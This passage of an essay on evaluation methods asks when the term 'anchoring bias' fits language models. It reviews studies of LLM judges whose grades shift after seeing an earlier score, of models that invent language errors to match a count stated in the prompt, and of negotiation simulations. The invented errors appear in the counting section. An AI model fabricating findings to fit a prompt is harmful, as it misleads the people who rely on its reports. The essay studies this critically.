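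Ibrahim and Cheng credit human comparisons with real advances and don't want researchers to give them up, but they question the habit of applying human normative judgements to model behaviour. Their criticism is a good reason not to call a model gullible or stubborn. It is a weaker objection to judging a model by a norm set by the task, because a calculator that returns 5 for 2 + 2 is wrong whether or not it has intentions.

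### Must the process be human?

In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue that requiring a model to work as people do can be a prejudice. They call it "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a model's way of solving a problem isn't genuine if it differs from the human way. Their argument applies to critics who would withhold the word "bias" from any model that doesn't work as people do. Millière and Rathkopf instead look at how general the model's method is. A model that has learned a general method of addition can add, even if people use another method, but one that looks up memorised sums cannot, because it would fail on new ones.

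Their argument is about abilities, but it also applies to errors. If a model consistently gives weight to random numbers by copying them, its estimates break the same norm as those of a person who recalls one-sided facts. Refusing to call this a bias because no human process is involved would hold models to a definition that nobody uses when judging the outputs themselves. The argument doesn't support the stronger claim that the model anchors *by* recalling one-sided facts. That claim names a particular process, so asking for evidence of that process isn't chauvinism.

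They anticipate the reply that human cognition is the only sensible standard of comparison, since people are the only undisputed example of thinking with language. They accept human cognition as a starting point, provided that researchers can revise their categories as they learn how models work. "Anchoring" could cover several processes in models, including some that no psychologist has described.

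Millière and Rathkopf also warn against inferring a missing ability from a poor result when something else in the test could have caused it. In one comparison they describe, people outperformed models on complicated sentences, but the people had received instructions and practice that the models had not. With a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well or better. Similarly, a model that shifts its estimate toward a random number when it has to answer immediately may not do so when it can reason first, so the test shows a bias only under that restriction.

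### Grading after an earlier score

Companies increasingly use language models to grade text, including text that other models wrote. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany et al., 2026) tested whether showing a model an earlier grade affects the grade it gives. Eight models graded 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. One version of the prompt contained only the task, text and criteria. A second added a note that the text was a revision. A third added the revision note, an attempt number and an earlier score, chosen at random from below the pass mark.

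With the full block, grades fell by an average of 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and 0.01 for Llama-3.1-8B. The fall was statistically reliable for seven of the eight models. But besides giving a score, the block implies that an earlier version failed, which could lower a grade without any pull towards that score. On one creative-writing task, the revision note alone accounted for 0.20 of GPT-4.1's 0.64-point fall. The probability that GPT-4.1's grade would begin with a 4 was almost the same whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9.

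A separate test on one summary, also with GPT-4.1, shows why the two effects need different names. The last column gives the change in the grade per extra point in the earlier score, a measure comparable to an anchoring index.

| Instruction | Grade without the block | Grade with the block | Difference | Change per point of earlier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 | 0.27 |
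| Analyse step by step | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 | 0.51 |
| Disregard the block | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 | −0.01 |

Under the standard instruction, GPT-4.1's grade followed the number. The warning removed this effect but not the overall fall in grades, so something other than the size of the number was lowering them. Step-by-step analysis, the remedy implied by the adjustment theory, made the grade follow the number more closely. It also widened the overall gap between grades given with and without the block, almost entirely by raising those given without it.

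Kapetanovic and colleagues judge the models by a norm of independence, under which each grade should rest on the current text. That is a reasonable requirement for a grading system, but the standard prompt did not state it and presented the random score as a real evaluation. GPT-4.1 did break an explicit instruction when the prompt included a warning to disregard the block, because its grades still fell by 0.46.

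The researchers also tested GPT-4.1 on 441 real messages that a company had to classify as compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older classifier had labelled 219 of them correctly. When the researchers showed GPT-4.1 a wrong earlier label for these messages, its accuracy fell from 76% to 68%. The older classifier had mislabelled the other 222. When the researchers showed GPT-4.1 those labels, the share it corrected fell from 22% to 11%.

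These are real errors, but some loss of accuracy was likely because every label shown was wrong. The older classifier had been right on 49.7% of the 441 messages. Without seeing a label, GPT-4.1 was right on about 48.8%, with the two groups combined. It would therefore have been reasonable for GPT-4.1 to give the older classifier's labels some weight. To find out whether it gave them too much, the researchers would have to show it the original labels, both right and wrong, and measure its accuracy across all the messages.

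The main result is that a block describing a failed earlier attempt lowered most models' grades. "Anchoring" fits as a description of GPT-4.1's grades on the one summary, where the size of the earlier score mattered. The study does not identify a human-like process, and Kapetanovic and colleagues say they would need a matching prompt with an irrelevant number to separate the effects of the block's parts.

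### Counting errors to order

In Yang's experiment, the prompt stated how many language errors a passage contained, and four of the six models reported close to that number even when it was false. The stated count was also part of what the evaluation scored. The score for a passage, called Count-F1, works out as

Count-F1 = 2 × the smaller count ÷ (reported count + true count)

The score does not depend on which errors the model found. The passage where GPT-4o invented five errors to reach the stated six actually contained four. The invented errors doubled the model's score, from 2 × 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.40 to 2 × 4 ÷ (6 + 4) = 0.80.

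The same thing happened on a larger scale, across 83 passages. Stating the true count raised Count-F1 by 0.22 on average, but a score based on the actual corrections rose by only 0.04. Even a false number could make the count more accurate. GPT-5.4 reported 7.3 too many errors on average when the prompt gave no number, but exactly two too many when the prompt overstated the count by two.

It is therefore fair to use "anchoring" descriptively for the two GPT and two Claude models, which is the only way Yang uses the word. Calling the shift itself a bias is harder to defend, because the models may have been following the prompt. Inventing errors, however, does break the norm of reporting only errors that exist. The two Gemini models barely responded to the number, but they missed two or three errors per passage in every condition, so their stability isn't evidence of good judgement. To describe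 the results without suggesting a cause, one can say that four models reported about as many errors as the prompt stated, sometimes by inventing them.

### Bargaining with a high first offer

Takenami and colleagues simulated price negotiations in which one model sold an item and another bought it, using 161 items from a public set of online listings. In one condition, the seller's prompt explained the anchoring effect and told the seller to use it by opening above its target price. Agreed prices rose for all four models tested in both roles. The increases, converted from the study's measure of utility, were about 26% to 44% of the gap between the buyer's and seller's target prices.

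The instruction may have changed other things besides the opening offer. In one apartment example, the seller's target was $2,550 and the buyer's was $1,530.

| | Seller's offers | Agreed price |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction about anchoring | $2,550, $2,300, $2,150 | $2,150 |
| Told to use anchoring | $2,750, $2,650, $2,450 | $2,450 |

The second seller opened $200 higher, but it also made a smaller first concession, $100 instead of $250. At $2,450, it offered to discuss including utilities or more flexible terms. The buyer's prompt allowed a higher price in return for "other perks", so the buyer may simply have followed its instructions. A fair test would fix the seller's later messages and vary only the first offer.

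An opening offer is also evidence about what a seller will accept, and a buyer who ignored it might lose the deal. Takenami and colleagues report that many buyers paid more than their maximum acceptable price. This doesn't clearly violate a norm, because the researchers calculated that maximum afterwards and never gave it to the buyers.

Their explanation of the buyers' satisfaction shows how easily researchers can attribute a human process to a model. In 32 of 50 negotiations that they examined closely, GPT-4o buyers gave higher satisfaction ratings after the high opening offer, even though prices were higher. The researchers suggest that the buyers saw the seller's concession as a success. People may well feel this way, but the experiment did not test whether anything similar produced the models' ratings. The researchers acknowledge the lack of evidence about mechanisms as a limitation.

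The result supports a statement such as "prices rose when the seller was prompted to open high and use anchoring". It doesn't isolate the effect of the opening number, show that the buyers judged badly, or identify how they decided.

### A graded vocabulary

More specific wording needs more specific evidence. When a prompt changes several things at once, as in the grading and negotiation studies, a researcher can conclude only that the new prompt changed the answers. The table starts with the case where the prompts differ only in the number.

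| Wording | Evidence that permits it |
|---|---|
| "Estimates shift towards the number" | A signed anchoring index reliably above 0 across many questions, with prompts that differ only in the number |
| "Anchoring bias" | The same, plus a stated norm and a shift larger than the norm allows |
| "Human-like anchoring" | A shift that the same conditions strengthen, weaken or remove in people and in the model |
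| "Anchoring by adjustment" | Candidate values that start at the anchor and move away from it, and estimates that change as adjustment predicts when the experimenter replaces one of those values |

A claim further down the table can be true even when one above it is false. A model could adjust from an informative anchor and stop at a reasonable estimate, which would be anchoring by adjustment without a bias. It could also copy random numbers in a way that people don't, which would be a bias but not a human-like one. If the shift in its estimates disappears when the experimenter removes the digits but keeps their meaning, "anchoring by copying" is as legitimate a name as "anchoring by adjustment".

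"Human-like" is the hardest of these terms to reduce to a number. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* originally planned a single score for how well a model replicates each human effect, but dropped it because any tolerance wide enough to suit five different effects was too wide to tell them apart. It instead reports the direction and size of each effect and the conditions under which it appears.

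The wording should also name those conditions. For gpt-oss-120b, "estimates shift towards the number" is true for invented quantities but false for familiar facts, which made up half of the experiment. Saying "gpt-oss-120b has an anchoring bias" would therefore be wrong for familiar facts. It would also be unproven for invented quantities, because the model had only the anchor to go on.
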